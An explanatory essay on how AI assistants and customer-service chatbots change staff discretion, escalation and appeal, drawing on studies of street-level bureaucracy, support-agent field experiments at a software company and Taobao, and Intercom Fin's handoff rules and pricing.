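# How AI assistants change discretion, escalation and appeal in organisations

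## What discretion, escalation and appeal are for

Organisations decide many individual cases, such as refunds, benefit claims, job applications and leave requests, by applying general rules that sometimes fit a case badly. Most therefore let staff use some judgement and pass hard cases to someone above them, and let the people affected ask for a second decision. AI assistants, meaning software that drafts replies, recommends decisions, ranks options or talks to customers directly, are now used in all three processes.

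A shop refunds goods that customers bring back within 30 days of purchase. A customer orders a £180 heater on 1 March, but the shop's warehouse delays it and it arrives on 5 April. It is too big for the room, so the customer brings it back the next day, unused, 36 days after buying it. The rule doesn't allow a refund. But the shop wrote the rule to give customers time to inspect goods and to keep them from returning worn ones, and refusing this customer serves neither purpose.

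Suppose the shop lets its clerks waive the time limit on anything worth up to £50. If the customer had brought back a £40 lamp, the clerk could have refunded it, exchanged it or refused. Discretion is this freedom to decide a case in more than one way without breaking the organisation's rules. The heater cost more than £50, so the clerk asks a supervisor, who can waive the time limit at any price. This is escalation, which means passing a case to someone with more authority or knowledge, who may decide it differently. The supervisor is busy, glances at the dates and refuses. The customer then appeals by writing to head office. In an appeal, the person affected by a decision asks the organisation to reconsider and possibly reverse it.

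Suppose that, instead of asking the supervisor, the clerk follows a standing instruction to send all late returns to a late-returns desk, where a colleague works under the same 30-day rule and £50 limit. Nobody who handles the case could give a different answer, though the customer may well think that someone more senior has it. Routing means sending a case to a queue or person by a preset rule, whether or not the receiver has more authority. It can serve the same purpose as escalation if the receiver happens to have wider powers, but the customer usually has no way of knowing. The same uncertainty applies when a chatbot passes a conversation to a person at a preset threshold.

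### Why organisations grant discretion and why they limit it

The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the classic account of discretion at the bottom of an organisation in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He wrote about American police officers, teachers, welfare workers and lower-court judges. He called them street-level bureaucrats, meaning public employees who deal with citizens directly and have considerable say over what those citizens get. He argued that their decisions and routines, added together, effectively become public policy, whatever the legislature intended.

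Lipsky thought this discretion would be very hard to remove. Some situations are too complicated for instructions written in advance, and some call for a response to the particular person, as when a judge sentences an offender or a teacher works out what a child can do. The clerk with the heater has local knowledge, having heard about the warehouse and seen the unopened box. Writing more rules does not necessarily reduce discretion. American welfare regulations were so long, and changed so often, that staff had to choose which ones to enforce.

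The case for limiting discretion is just as concrete. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority adopted a rule to integrate its housing projects racially. Staff had to offer each applicant places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy ratios. Many employees disliked the rule because they wanted to keep serving the elderly, poor white tenants they had traditionally favoured. They interpreted the exceptions generously for those applicants, told them how to qualify as emergencies, and let other people's files go missing. The plan failed. Doctors in the hospitals for American military veterans also stretched an exception, but for a different purpose. The rules barred them from treating outpatients, except for tests before an expected admission, and Lipsky inferred that they were using the exception to treat patients they never expected to admit. When the hospitals began to allow outpatient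 care openly, the number of patients under the exception at one hospital fell from 122 to 73 within five months. Deciding whether staff should have less discretion therefore requires knowing not just that they bend rules, but whom this helps and who loses a place as a result.

Judging each case individually takes time, which also limits discretion. Lipsky's earlier paper, *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969), described big-city judges with tens of thousands of cases a year who set bail and passed sentence without knowing the defendant's background. These judges formally had wide discretion but in practice followed a routine. This matters for any comparison with AI, because the human decision that a tool replaces was often hurried.

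### From the clerk to the system designer

Computers moved discretion to different people. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this shift in the Dutch student-grant office. Officials there once judged each applicant individually. They knew many of the students and sometimes rang them to ask how they were doing. They also decided that a young woman needed a smaller grant than a young man because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for their own education.

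The office began to mechanise in the mid-1960s, at first only to store records and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, because printed decisions needed fixed categories, and those categories determined what information the office collected. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer-generated decision. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy, in which staff work through a screen that has already largely structured the decision. After a detailed new law in 1986, clerks mostly typed in forms, and a person assessed an application only if the student lodged a formal objection. From the mid-1990s the typing also began to disappear as applicants entered their own data. This last stage is the system-level bureaucracy, in which staff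 build and maintain systems, manage production or answer queries and objections, and no one handles ordinary cases.

Dutch speeding fines changed in the same way. Before 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a road sign had been missing. Under the later system a camera records the car and a central computer issues a fixed fine. The driver can still appeal to the prosecutor, but the law no longer lets the prosecutor reduce the fine because a sign was missing.

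When software applies a rule, somebody still has to decide what its vague terms mean, but now a designer decides once for everybody. Designers at the student-grant office based an algorithm on one reading of the travel-expense rules, and an administrative court later rejected that reading. A wrong definition in the software affects every applicant it covers, while a prejudiced official harms the people whose cases that official handles. The software error is also, at least in principle, easier to find and to correct in one go.

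In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) credit automated decision systems with much faster processing, less paperwork and an end to individual officials' prejudices in allocating benefits. They also found two old Dutch systems in which even the IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the process, so the claim that such systems are easier to correct seems optimistic. The account covers only agencies that apply if/then rules to very many similar cases. Bovens and Zouridis left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way.

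An AI assistant that proposes a decision to a member of staff recreates the screen-level stage. *Automation and discretion* (De Boer and Raaphorst, 2021) surveyed 549 inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority, 82 of whom used a system called INSPECT. It generated a verdict on whether a business complied with the rules, and inspectors needed a supervisor's permission to depart from it. INSPECT users felt they had less discretion than other inspectors and applied rules more strictly, but the loss of perceived discretion did not explain the stricter enforcement. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, they also took more account of the opinions of colleagues and others. All the effects were small, two were statistically significant only at the looser 10% level, and a survey taken at one moment cannot establish that the system caused them. The results are evidence that discretion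 narrows somewhat when such software is introduced, but not that it disappears.

### Knowledge, authority and the option of leaving

Economists explain escalation by pointing out that knowledge is expensive. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) models an organisation in which it is costly to match each problem with someone who knows how to solve it. The natural arrangement is for front-line workers to learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and for specialists to take the rest. Suppose a refund desk gets 200 requests a week and ten of them require knowledge of customs law. It would be wasteful to teach customs law to all twenty clerks when one specialist can handle those ten requests. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg) surveys later work and describes the empirical evidence as still at an early stage but favourable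 so far.

By this logic, a tool that gives clerks the specialist's answer should let them settle more cases themselves, which is a real saving. But the arrangement depends on someone recognising an exception. If the shop records only the date of purchase, the heater looks like any other late return, and nobody escalates it.

Having the right to decide is also different from deciding. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In their model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate, but only a superior who has learned about the options has a reason to. The subordinate's recommendation therefore decides the matter when the subordinate is informed and the superior is not. If the superior becomes informed with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability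 *e*, this happens with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. For example, if a supervisor properly looks into two refund cases in ten and a clerk understands nine in ten, the supervisor has formal authority over every refund, but the clerk has real authority over 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of them. Overload and urgency increase this share.

In this model, an uninformed supervisor who rejects the recommendation may pick something worse, so approving it is sensible as long as the two parties' interests overlap enough. When software makes the recommendation and the clerk approves it, the clerk keeps the right to decide, but much of the real authority passes to whoever built and configured the software. Aghion and Tirole add that people put more effort into learning about a case when nobody can overrule them. A clerk who expects the system's answer to prevail therefore has less reason to ask about the warehouse.

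The customer has some power too. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to bad treatment: exit, which is leaving, and voice, which is complaining in the hope of a change. The customer with the heater can shop elsewhere next time or write to head office. Leaving is easier than spending an evening on a letter, but the shop learns far less from it about what went wrong. An appeal procedure is a form of voice with a set channel and somebody obliged to answer.

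Appeals therefore matter most to people who cannot easily leave. Lipsky pointed out that people rarely get to choose their court, police force or welfare office, and that a client who speaks up forcefully risks antagonising the workers who decide the case. Employees can resign, but few would give up their job over one disputed decision.

### Deference and justified reliance

Deference means following a system's output because the system gave it, without judging the case independently. A common cause is automation bias, the tendency to give an automated recommendation more weight than its record warrants. People with this bias accept wrong outputs and overlook problems that the system failed to flag.

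Following a system can be reasonable, however. Suppose a refund tool gets 95 cases in 100 right and an unaided clerk gets 88. A clerk who knows this and follows the tool on ordinary returns will make fewer mistakes, and that is justified reliance. But the tool may still be wrong most of the time on some kinds of case, such as late deliveries, because it has only the purchase date to go on. Accepting its answer there, when the clerk can see the unopened box on the counter, is deference. An observer who sees only a click on "accept" cannot tell reliance from deference without accuracy figures for that kind of case and some evidence that staff depart from the tool when it is plainly wrong.

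A study of public agencies by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, which Bovens and Zouridis cite, found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where an expert system (software that applies coded rules to the facts of a case) fully supported the decision. Most errors came where its support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis suggested in a footnote that the screen-level office, half human and half automated, may therefore be the worst of the three types. One study of rule-based software from 2000 is limited evidence for such a broad claim, but it is a good reason not to assume that adding a person to an automated process makes it safer.

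Staff can also have a motive to defer. Lipsky noticed that officials often claimed to have no discretion when they did, because saying "It's the law" ended the argument and spared them responsibility for the outcome. Saying "The system won't let me", which is sometimes true, works equally well.

Relying on an AI assistant causes problems on appeal even when the reliance is justified. If the head-office reviewer consults the same tool as the clerk, and trusts it for the same good reasons, the appeal repeats the first decision. A legal right to human review then does little for the customer unless the reviewer looks at something new.

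When an AI tool takes part in decisions, it matters who frames the options. A clerk whose screen offers "refuse" and "exchange" may never think of a refund. Such framing is much older than AI. Lipsky describes Carl Hosticka's study of two American legal-aid offices where lawyers began interviews by working through standard forms. In an average 35-minute interview, the lawyer interrupted the client 10.4 times, often while the client was trying to explain the problem in a different order, and the client interrupted the lawyer 3.8 times. An office that collects only the facts its categories anticipate will tend to find that everyone fits those categories.

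In some organisations the clerk or the customer can send a case upward, and in others only a preset rule can. Zouridis and colleagues report that computers decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that the Dutch tax authority received each year, and that fraud-risk rules picked out the remainder for officials to handle. Because those rules select suspicious returns, an honest taxpayer in unusual circumstances has to object after the decision to have a person consider the case.

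The last question is who can reverse the result and whether the reversal takes effect. This is the core of contestability, the extent to which an affected person can in practice challenge a decision and get it changed. In the Dutch benefit and tax systems that Zouridis and colleagues studied, other agencies reused each decision as data for their own decisions. When an official withdrew a decision that the system had already stored as a code, staff could not delete the code and could only attach a note that it was wrong.

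## Suggested replies on support agents' screens

The mildest way to bring an AI assistant into casework is to put a suggested reply on an employee's screen and leave the employee free to send, edit or ignore it. Two large field studies tested such tools in customer support, where the employees who answer customers are called agents. One tool went live at an American software company in late 2020, and the other on the Chinese shopping platform Taobao in January 2024. Both predate the language models that companies use now, which probably make better suggestions but would not by themselves give agents more authority.

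### A software company's help desk

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) covers 5,172 support agents and about 3 million chats between September 2019 and June 2021. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, worked for a company that sells business software to small American firms. Customers asked mostly about payroll, tax and account access. Chats lasted about 40 minutes on average, and much of that time was spent identifying the technical problem.

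The tool ran on a version of GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, which the vendor had trained further on past support chats. The training data included whether each chat had solved the problem, how long it had taken and whether the company considered the agent a top performer. The vendor and the company therefore decided what counted as a good reply before any agent saw a suggestion. During a chat, the tool showed suggested replies and links to technical documents to the agent but not to the customer. It suggested nothing when it had too little training data for the situation, and 30–40% of chats normally passed without any suggestions.

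Agents received the tool at different times, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, because the vendor could train only a few at once and the company had paid for a limited number of licences. The researchers could therefore compare how agents' results changed after they got the tool with how results changed over the same months among agents without it. The comparison is weaker than a randomised experiment, since managers chose who went first. A small randomised pilot preceded the rollout, but the researchers had no record of who was in its control group.

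Agents with the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour, an increase of 0.30 on an average of 1.97. An issue counted as resolved if the company's own algorithm scored the chat as solved, based on its text and the customer's later contacts with the company. Nearly all of the gain came from speed, as chats became 3.7 minutes shorter and agents handled more of them at once. The share of chats resolved was already 82% and rose by a statistically insignificant 1.3 percentage points. Customer satisfaction did not change.

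Agents in the bottom fifth on earlier performance gained most, resolving 36% more issues per hour, while those in the top fifth resolved no more than before. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. These results fit Garicano's account of escalation, because the tool made some hard-to-acquire knowledge easy to get. It saved the most time, about 14%, on fairly uncommon topics, compared with about 10% on the payroll and account questions that every agent knew well.

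Customers probably got more consistent service as well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the wording of chats and found that weak and strong agents wrote more alike once they had the tool. They call this evidence only suggestive, because the topics of the chats may have changed too. A customer with a payroll problem doesn't benefit from an agent's freedom to give a worse answer than a colleague would.

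### How often agents followed the suggestions

The vendor counted an agent as adhering to a suggestion if the agent copied the text or typed something very similar. Adherence averaged 38% and rose over time among agents of every level of skill and experience. Agents with more than a year in the job started at 30% and those with less than three months at 37%, but the gap closed within five months. The third of agents with the lowest initial adherence, under 20%, reached about 50% by the fifth month. Only the third with the highest initial adherence showed no rise, staying just above 50%.

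The most skilled agents increased their adherence to the suggestions as fast as everyone else, even though their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these agents may have been relying on the tool too much. When an adequate reply is already on the screen, an agent may not think it worth the effort to write a better one. That would be deference, and it could also harm later versions of the tool, which learn from the best agents' chats.

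But adherence would also rise if agents were learning that the suggestions were good. Agents who followed the most suggestions in their first month increased their resolutions per hour by close to 25%, and those who followed the fewest by 10%. Some of this difference may be due to the kind of agent who chooses to follow suggestions. Better evidence comes from technical failures that left agents without suggestions for minutes or hours. During these failures, agents who had followed the tool closely still finished chats faster than they had before they used it, whereas agents who had mostly ignored it did not. The first group had apparently learned from using the tool. The researchers could measure only the length of these chats, so the agents may have become faster but not more accurate.

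### Refunds and returns at Alibaba

The software company's chats usually had a correct technical answer, but Taobao's after-sales customers may want something that the platform's rules do not allow. Taobao's agents handle refunds, returns, exchanges, repairs and shipping fees when a chatbot has failed to settle the matter. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 of these agents, all with less than a year in the job. Alibaba, which owns Taobao, randomly chose 2,895 of them to have an AI assistant from 23 January to 19 February 2024.

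The assistant used Alibaba's Qwen language models and showed the agent a one-line diagnosis of the customer's problem and a one-line proposed solution. The agent could send either with one click. Agents who had the assistant used a suggestion in 21.5% of their chats, and about four times out of five they sent it unedited. Unedited use grew steadily over the four weeks, while edited use stayed roughly level.

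Because so many suggestions went unused, Ni and colleagues estimated the effect of having access to the assistant separately from the effect of using it. Access was randomly assigned, so agents with and without it can be compared fairly. But agents chose when to use the assistant, and those with low ratings used it more, so comparing users with non-users would mix up the tool's effect with differences in skill. The researchers instead divided the effect of access by the amount of use it produced. Access raised customer ratings by 0.042 points and the share of chats in which agents used a suggestion by 22.8 percentage points. Dividing 0.042 by 0.228 gives 0.184 points, the estimated effect of going from no use to use in every chat, for agents who used the assistant because they had received it.

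| Outcome | Average | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 35.5 seconds | 7.9% shorter | 27.6% shorter |
| Length of chat | 466 seconds | 1.1% shorter | 4.1% shorter |
| Customer rating, out of 5 | 3.49 | up 0.04 | up 0.18 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | 34% | down 1.2 points | down 5.4 points |
| Same customer back with the same problem within three days | 38% | no change | no change |

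The division is valid only if access made no difference to agents who never used the assistant. The researchers' check was reassuring for speed but less so for ratings. Among agents who never used a suggestion, ratings rose by an estimated 0.039 points, almost as much as in the whole group. That estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but it makes the estimated effect of use on ratings less reliable than the estimated effect of access.

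The most informative result is that repeat contacts did not change, even though ratings improved. The margin of error on the effect of access is about 0.4 percentage points either way, so the result isn't due to a shortage of data. Ni and colleagues explain it by the limits on agents' authority. Alibaba's standard operating procedures set out what an agent may offer, and they stayed the same throughout the experiment. The assistant could help an agent find the problem sooner and explain the outcome more pleasantly, but it could not add a solution that the rules did not permit.

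The paper says that agents "retained discretion", meaning that they could choose whether to send the suggested text. Their discretion over the case itself, such as whether to refund a late return, did not change. An agent who writes every reply by hand may still be allowed only one answer.

### Could agents tell good suggestions from bad?

Neither study has an independent record of which suggestions were right, but the Alibaba data allow a rough check. Agents had to record the type of problem at the end of each chat, such as a refund or a repair, and the researchers checked whether the assistant's suggestion was about the same type. Agents used 22.8% of the suggestions that matched and 19.1% of those that did not.

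This small gap is less worrying than it may seem, because many mismatches probably didn't mean that the assistant had misunderstood the case. The researchers sorted suggestions by keyword and counted many generic ones, such as an offer of help, as mismatches, although sending one does no harm. Conversely, an agent who accepts a wrong diagnosis may record it at the end, and the suggestion then counts as a match. The figures show that agents were slightly selective, but not how often they sent a customer a wrong answer because it was on the screen.

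Five months after the experiment, Alibaba surveyed agents who had taken part, and 834 replied. Of these, 67% said they tended to follow the assistant in busy periods, 52% in complex cases that required checking the customer's history, and only 28% in simple cases. The experiment's records do not support the answer about busy periods, since agents used suggestions slightly less when they had more chats open. Following the assistant in complex cases matters more for discretion, because the standard answer is most likely to be wrong in those cases.

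As at the software company, the best agents did worse with the assistant. Ni and colleagues divided agents into fifths by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the experiment. In the top fifth, access to the assistant lowered ratings by an estimated 0.28 points and raised repeat contacts by 0.9 percentage points. In the bottom fifth, it raised ratings by 0.81 points. The researchers think the assistant disrupted the top agents' way of working. Divided attention looks like a more likely cause than bad advice, because these agents spent longer in other open chats and replied more slowly in the later stages when they used the assistant, and most of the extra repeat contacts came within ten minutes of the chat ending.

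Luck may explain some of this pattern. An agent who reached the top fifth partly through a lucky month would tend to fall back the next month, and an unlucky agent at the bottom would tend to recover, with or without the assistant. Comparing top agents who had the tool with top agents who didn't would remove this effect, but the published regressions list controls for each agent and each day, and none for how ratings in each fifth would have changed anyway. The rise in average ratings at the bottom, from 2.18 to 2.98, also looks too large for the tool alone to explain, because the agents used suggestions in only 39% of their chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for the same problem in their figures for resolutions per hour and found no strong sign of it. Both studies found some loss of quality among the best agents, so the loss is probably real, but Alibaba's estimate of its size is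 doubtful.

### Fewer requests for a manager, and quieter customers

Customers at the software company also asked for a manager less often when agents had these tools. In the main regression, such requests fell by 0.875 percentage points, compared with an average of 3.77% of chats over the whole sample. That is a drop of about 23%, or roughly nine fewer requests per thousand chats. The paper's text gives a similar percentage fall, almost 25%, but from a higher baseline of about 6%, which would mean about fifteen fewer requests per thousand.

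At Taobao, customers contributed less to the conversation when agents used the assistant. Their messages were about 9% shorter. In every ten chats, they sent about eight pictures instead of nine, and about two additional brief affirmations such as "yes" or "okay". Agents sent more messages for each one they received. Customers' messages stayed shorter later in the chat, after the assistant had stopped making suggestions.

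Perhaps the agents were handling problems better, which would give customers less reason to ask for a manager. The software company's results give this some support. Customers' messages became more positive by half a standard deviation, a large change, and neither resolution rates nor satisfaction fell on average. Requests for a manager also seem to have fallen most for the less skilled and less experienced agents, who had improved most, although those estimates are noisy. At Taobao, an agent who opens with the right diagnosis spares the customer from explaining the problem. A customer who wants a faster exchange, for example, only has to accept the agent's offer to speed it up.

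Customers may instead have had less opportunity to object. The software company's vendor had trained its tool to favour empathetic replies, and a customer who has been treated kindly is less likely to demand a manager, whether or not the answer was correct. Customers' tone improved far more clearly than the resolution rate did. Agents also had a reason to end chats quickly, because bonuses, usually based on chats per hour and resolution rates, made up an estimated 20–40% of their pay.

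At Taobao, a ready-made diagnosis may settle what the conversation is about before the customer has described what happened. Suppose the customer with the late heater contacts an online shop, and the agent begins by telling them that the return is outside the 30-day limit and no refund is available. This is accurate, so the customer may well reply "okay" and never mention the delay at the warehouse. A missing photograph can matter in the same way, since it may be the only evidence that goods arrived damaged. The standard forms in Lipsky's legal-aid example created the same difficulty.

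We cannot tell from the software company's data which account is right. The data include requests for a manager, but not how many customers then reached one or how often the manager gave a different answer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer requests as a measure of customers' confidence in the agent, which is reasonable, but confidence can be misplaced. The company also scored resolution as a monthly average for each agent, so nobody can check whether the chats in which customers stopped asking for a manager ended well. The benign account still seems more likely for this company, and little was probably lost, because a manager cannot change how payroll software works.

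Alibaba's data are better in one respect, because random assignment rules out most other causes of the change in customers' behaviour. But the study does not report requests for a manager, and repeat contact is a poor measure of error, since customers may try again after a correct refusal or give up after a wrong one. The same repeat rate could therefore result from equally good decisions, or from better decisions for some customers while others stopped pursuing valid claims. Ratings can't separate these possibilities either, because only about 15% of chats received one, and a customer who doesn't know an exception exists may give five stars to the agent who overlooked it.

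The simplest explanation of the Alibaba results is that agents delivered much the same decisions faster and more pleasantly. Customers' higher ratings show that they value this, but a manager would be wrong to take those ratings as evidence that agents were deciding more cases correctly.

### Counting wrongly settled cases

To choose between the two accounts, a company would need to know how many cases its agents settled wrongly and how many of those customers objected. Suppose that without the tool, agents settle 100 of every 1,000 cases wrongly, and 40 of those 100 customers ask for a manager or come back. With the tool, only 30 do. If wrong decisions have fallen to 75, the same 40% of affected customers still object, and the tool has improved the service. If agents still make 100 wrong decisions, the tool has stopped ten customers with good reason to object from doing so.

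A company could find the missing number by drawing a random sample of closed chats from agents with and without the tool. Experienced reviewers would decide each case again without knowing which group it came from or what the tool had suggested. They would need to separate cases where the agent misapplied the rules from cases where the agent followed them but a supervisor could have made an exception, because better suggestions could reduce misapplied rules, but exceptions need someone with wider authority.

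Records of actual escalations would help too. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), which covers another Alibaba experiment, plots when escalations happen during a chat and how negative the customer's messages are as it proceeds. The company would also have to record whether the person who took over changed the answer. If requests for a manager fall and managers reverse a smaller share of the decisions that still reach them, agents are probably getting more cases right. If requests fall but the share stays the same, customers with good grounds to ask for a manager may be giving up along with the rest.

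When customers write less and send fewer photographs, the chat record may lack the facts that would show a decision to be wrong, and a reviewer who reads only that record will tend to agree with the agent. For at least some of the sampled cases, the company would therefore have to contact the customer and ask what happened.

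## When a customer-service chatbot hands over to a person

In the studies of the software company and Taobao, a human agent handled every chat. Many companies now have a chatbot answer first, and a person sees the case only after a handoff, when the AI system passes the conversation to them. The handoff rules therefore determine which customers get a human judgement.

Intercom, an American software company, publishes detailed rules and prices for its chatbot, Fin. Fin resolves more than a million conversations a week, according to Stripe, the payments company that handles its billing. Firms can run it inside Intercom's support software or connect it to another company's.

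### One conversation with Fin

Suppose the shop with the £180 heater sells online and uses Fin. The customer writes that the heater came late and is too big, and asks to return it.

The shop may have set escalation rules, which are conditions on data such as the order's value or whether Fin classes the message as negative. Perrott explains in *Manage Fin AI Agent's escalation guidance and rules* that when a rule matches, Fin hands the conversation over with a short message, without answering the question. A shop could use such a rule to send every return above £50 to a person.

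If no rule matches, Fin answers from the shop's help content, probably by citing the 30-day limit. It may ask a question first if the request is unclear. The next step depends on the customer.

| What the customer does | What Fin does by default |
|---|---|
| Clearly asks for a person | Hands over at once |
| Asks for a person straight after Fin introduces itself | Offers a handoff |
| Writes only "agent" or "support" | Offers a handoff |
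| Shows anger or frustration | Offers a handoff, sometimes after another attempt to help |
| Repeats the same point over three turns | Offers a handoff |
| Leaves after an answer | Counts the conversation as resolved |
| Leaves after a clarifying question | Closes the conversation without counting it as resolved |

The shop can change these defaults with written instructions in ordinary language. Intercom's documentation is inconsistent about whether an instruction can prevent a handoff entirely. Perrott writes that it can, but Fin's guide for firms with other support software, in a version from late November 2026, warns that the bot may not follow such an instruction when a customer clearly asks for a person. The two guides also differ on whether Fin can offer a handoff more than once in a conversation.

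Some customers cannot reach a person. If the shop has not set up a destination for handoffs, Fin never offers a handoff. Perrott also gives an example in which customers on a free plan get a message pointing them to an online community, while everyone else goes to a support inbox. A business may reasonably decide not to staff a free service, but its free users then have no one to correct a billing error.

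Both guides advise firms to offer handoffs sparingly, because most customers accept the offer even when Fin could have solved the problem. This is sensible for password resets, but applying it to disputed refunds means assuming that Fin's answer would have been right.

### What the receiving person can do

Escalation rules determine when Fin hands over a conversation, but not who receives it. The shop sets up a separate workflow to assign conversations to an inbox. Intercom's *Escalate to a human* explains that, by default, Fin summarises the conversation in an internal note for the staff member.

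Customers value this kind of continuity. In *Operational Strategies for Customer Service*, Dada, Hathaway and Kagan surveyed 202 people about "warm" transfers, in which the first agent briefs the next one, and "cold" transfers, in which the customer starts again. Respondents rated their satisfaction at 3.80 out of 5 for warm transfers and 2.53 for cold ones, and 72% preferred a warm transfer even if it meant a longer wait. But a summary also influences how the staff member sees the case. If Fin's note records a refund request outside the 30-day limit but omits the delay at the warehouse, the staff member starts with facts that favour a refusal.

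This process does not give the recipient more authority than the bot. If the heater case goes to a clerk who can waive the time limit only up to £50, the clerk can apologise and repeat the refusal. In this example the handover is only routing, although Intercom calls it an escalation. Fin's training course uses the more accurate term, advising firms to decide in advance which conversations need a person and let Fin handle "the routing automatically".

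A handoff to a person with the same powers as the bot can still help. The person may understand a confused message that the bot misread, or notice that the case deserves a supervisor's attention. A handoff helps much less when the bot has understood the case and the problem is the rule.

Firms can also involve a person without a handoff. Fin has a setting called "Ask for input", which holds back its reply and shows a draft to a staff member. Fin then uses their answer to write the final version. The firm can have Fin wait indefinitely or send the original draft after a set time. With a time limit, an overworked employee who never opens the request in effect approves the reply. Perrott recommends the setting for cases where staff usually just confirm something. It probably saves time in those cases, but the firm shouldn't count an unopened draft as human review.

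### What Intercom charges for

As of August 2026, Intercom charged $0.99 for each "outcome" in customer support, at most once per conversation, according to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. Firms that use Fin with other support software pay a base fee of $49 a month, which covers the first 50 outcomes, and $0.99 for each further outcome, according to Fin's price guide from May 2026.

The main outcome is a resolution, which Fin records when it has answered and the customer either confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom calls the second case an assumed resolution. In the version of Fin for other support software, this is recorded after the customer has been silent for 24 hours. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom cancels the charge.

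Intercom also charges for some handoffs. A firm can write a procedure, a series of steps for Fin to carry out, that ends by passing the case to a person. Suppose the shop's procedure has Fin collect an order number and a photograph of the heater, then send the case to the returns desk. The shop pays $0.99 when Fin completes those steps, although nobody has yet decided whether to give a refund. If the customer simply asks for a person, or Fin detects frustration and hands over, the shop pays nothing.

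A firm can have Fin collect more information before a handoff. Sher writes that if a customer asks for a person, is asked for details and then stops replying, Intercom counts the conversation as resolved and charges for it. This conflicts with the promise elsewhere in the same document that a firm never pays when a customer explicitly asks for a human.

In Stripe's account, Intercom's head of pricing, Aisling O'Reilly, argues for charging only when Fin resolves a query. When Fin launched in 2023, buyers hesitated to pay for something that might not work, and this model moved that risk to Intercom. Charging for each employee who used the software would have cut Intercom's income as Fin replaced staff, and charging for each conversation would have billed firms even when Fin failed. O'Reilly says that "for us to win, our users have to win," so the whole company now concentrates on raising resolution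 rates.

This is a good argument against the alternatives, but it depends on what counts as a resolution. Intercom charges the same $0.99 for a customer who reads a wrong answer, gives up and shops elsewhere as for one whose problem is solved. Sher openly confirms that Intercom bills for a frustrated customer who just leaves, and suggests escalation rules to make this less likely. Intercom earns nothing if Fin hands the same customer over to a person, so a bot that hands over slightly too rarely would bring in more money in the short run. But firms that discover they are losing customers can cancel.

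The usual checks would not find these customers. Fin's advice on measurement is to have staff flag whether each handoff needed a person. That identifies unnecessary handoffs, but staff never see the customers who needed a person and left. To find them, a firm would have to follow up a sample of the chats it assumed were resolved, as it would with chats closed by its human agents.

### When handing over saves the firm money

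The firm that buys the bot has its own reason to avoid handoffs, since staff cost far more per case than Fin's $0.99. Suppose a person costs $10 per case, $9.01 more than Fin. The $10 figure and the losses below are illustrative.

Let *q* be the chance that the bot's answer is right, and *L* the loss that the firm itself bears if the answer is wrong. Letting the bot answer costs the firm $0.99 plus an expected loss of (1 − *q*) × *L*. Giving the case to a person costs $10, assuming for now that the person is always right. The firm therefore saves money by handing over when

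(1 − *q*) × *L* > $9.01,

or equivalently when *q* is below 1 − 9.01/*L*.

| Loss the firm bears from an error | The firm hands over when the bot's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| $12 | 0.25 |
| $30 | 0.70 |
| $200 | 0.955 |

A wrong answer might cost a customer a $200 refund. If the firm would bear only $12 of that loss, through occasional complaints and lost sales, it keeps the case with the bot even when the bot is more likely wrong than right. If it had to bear the full $200, it would hand the case to a person even when the bot was 95% likely to be right. With an excellent bot and a perfect estimate of *q*, a firm that bears only $12 would still hand over too rarely from the customer's point of view.

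A shop loses money immediately when its bot wrongly grants a refund, but not when it wrongly refuses one. A shop that strictly followed this formula would therefore send doubtful payments to a person and let the bot handle doubtful refusals. Firms have a financial reason to do this, but they may not, since many care about their reputation or about treating people fairly.

People also make mistakes, so if a person is right with probability *h*, the firm should hand over when (*h* − *q*) × *L* exceeds the extra cost. With *h* at 0.9, the threshold for a $30 loss falls from 0.70 to 0.60. If the person has the same information as the bot and must apply the same rule, *h* equals *q*, and the handoff costs $9.01 without improving the decision. The firm then needs to give someone the power to make exceptions before more handoffs would help.

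Queues also affect when a handover is worthwhile. Dada and colleagues model an agent who tries possible solutions in turn and decides after each failure whether to continue or transfer the customer to an expert. The most profitable choice depends on how many customers are waiting and whether an expert is free. Simple cut-off rules perform nearly as well as the best possible policy in their numerical experiments. If a busy queue raises the extra cost of a person from $9.01 to $14, the threshold for a $30 loss drops from 0.70 to about 0.53. Two customers with identical problems may then get different treatment because one wrote when the queue was longer.

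### Hassle as a way to screen claims

A firm can also save money by letting customers reach a person but making it tiresome to do so. In *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, Dukes and Zhu (2019) model a support department with two levels. Agents at the first level can pay only limited compensation, and a customer who wants more must take the claim to a manager. Dukes and Zhu call the time and annoyance this involves a "hassle cost".

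Suppose a shop's first-level agents can offer only a £20 voucher, but a manager can refund the whole £180. Reaching the manager takes an evening, which each customer values at £50. A customer with a good claim to the refund would gain £160 more by persisting, so persists. Someone with a £45 complaint would gain only £25 more, so accepts the voucher. A dishonest customer with a one-in-ten chance of fooling the manager expects to gain only £16 more, and also gives up. The shop therefore avoids paying both the false claim and the full amount of the small valid one.

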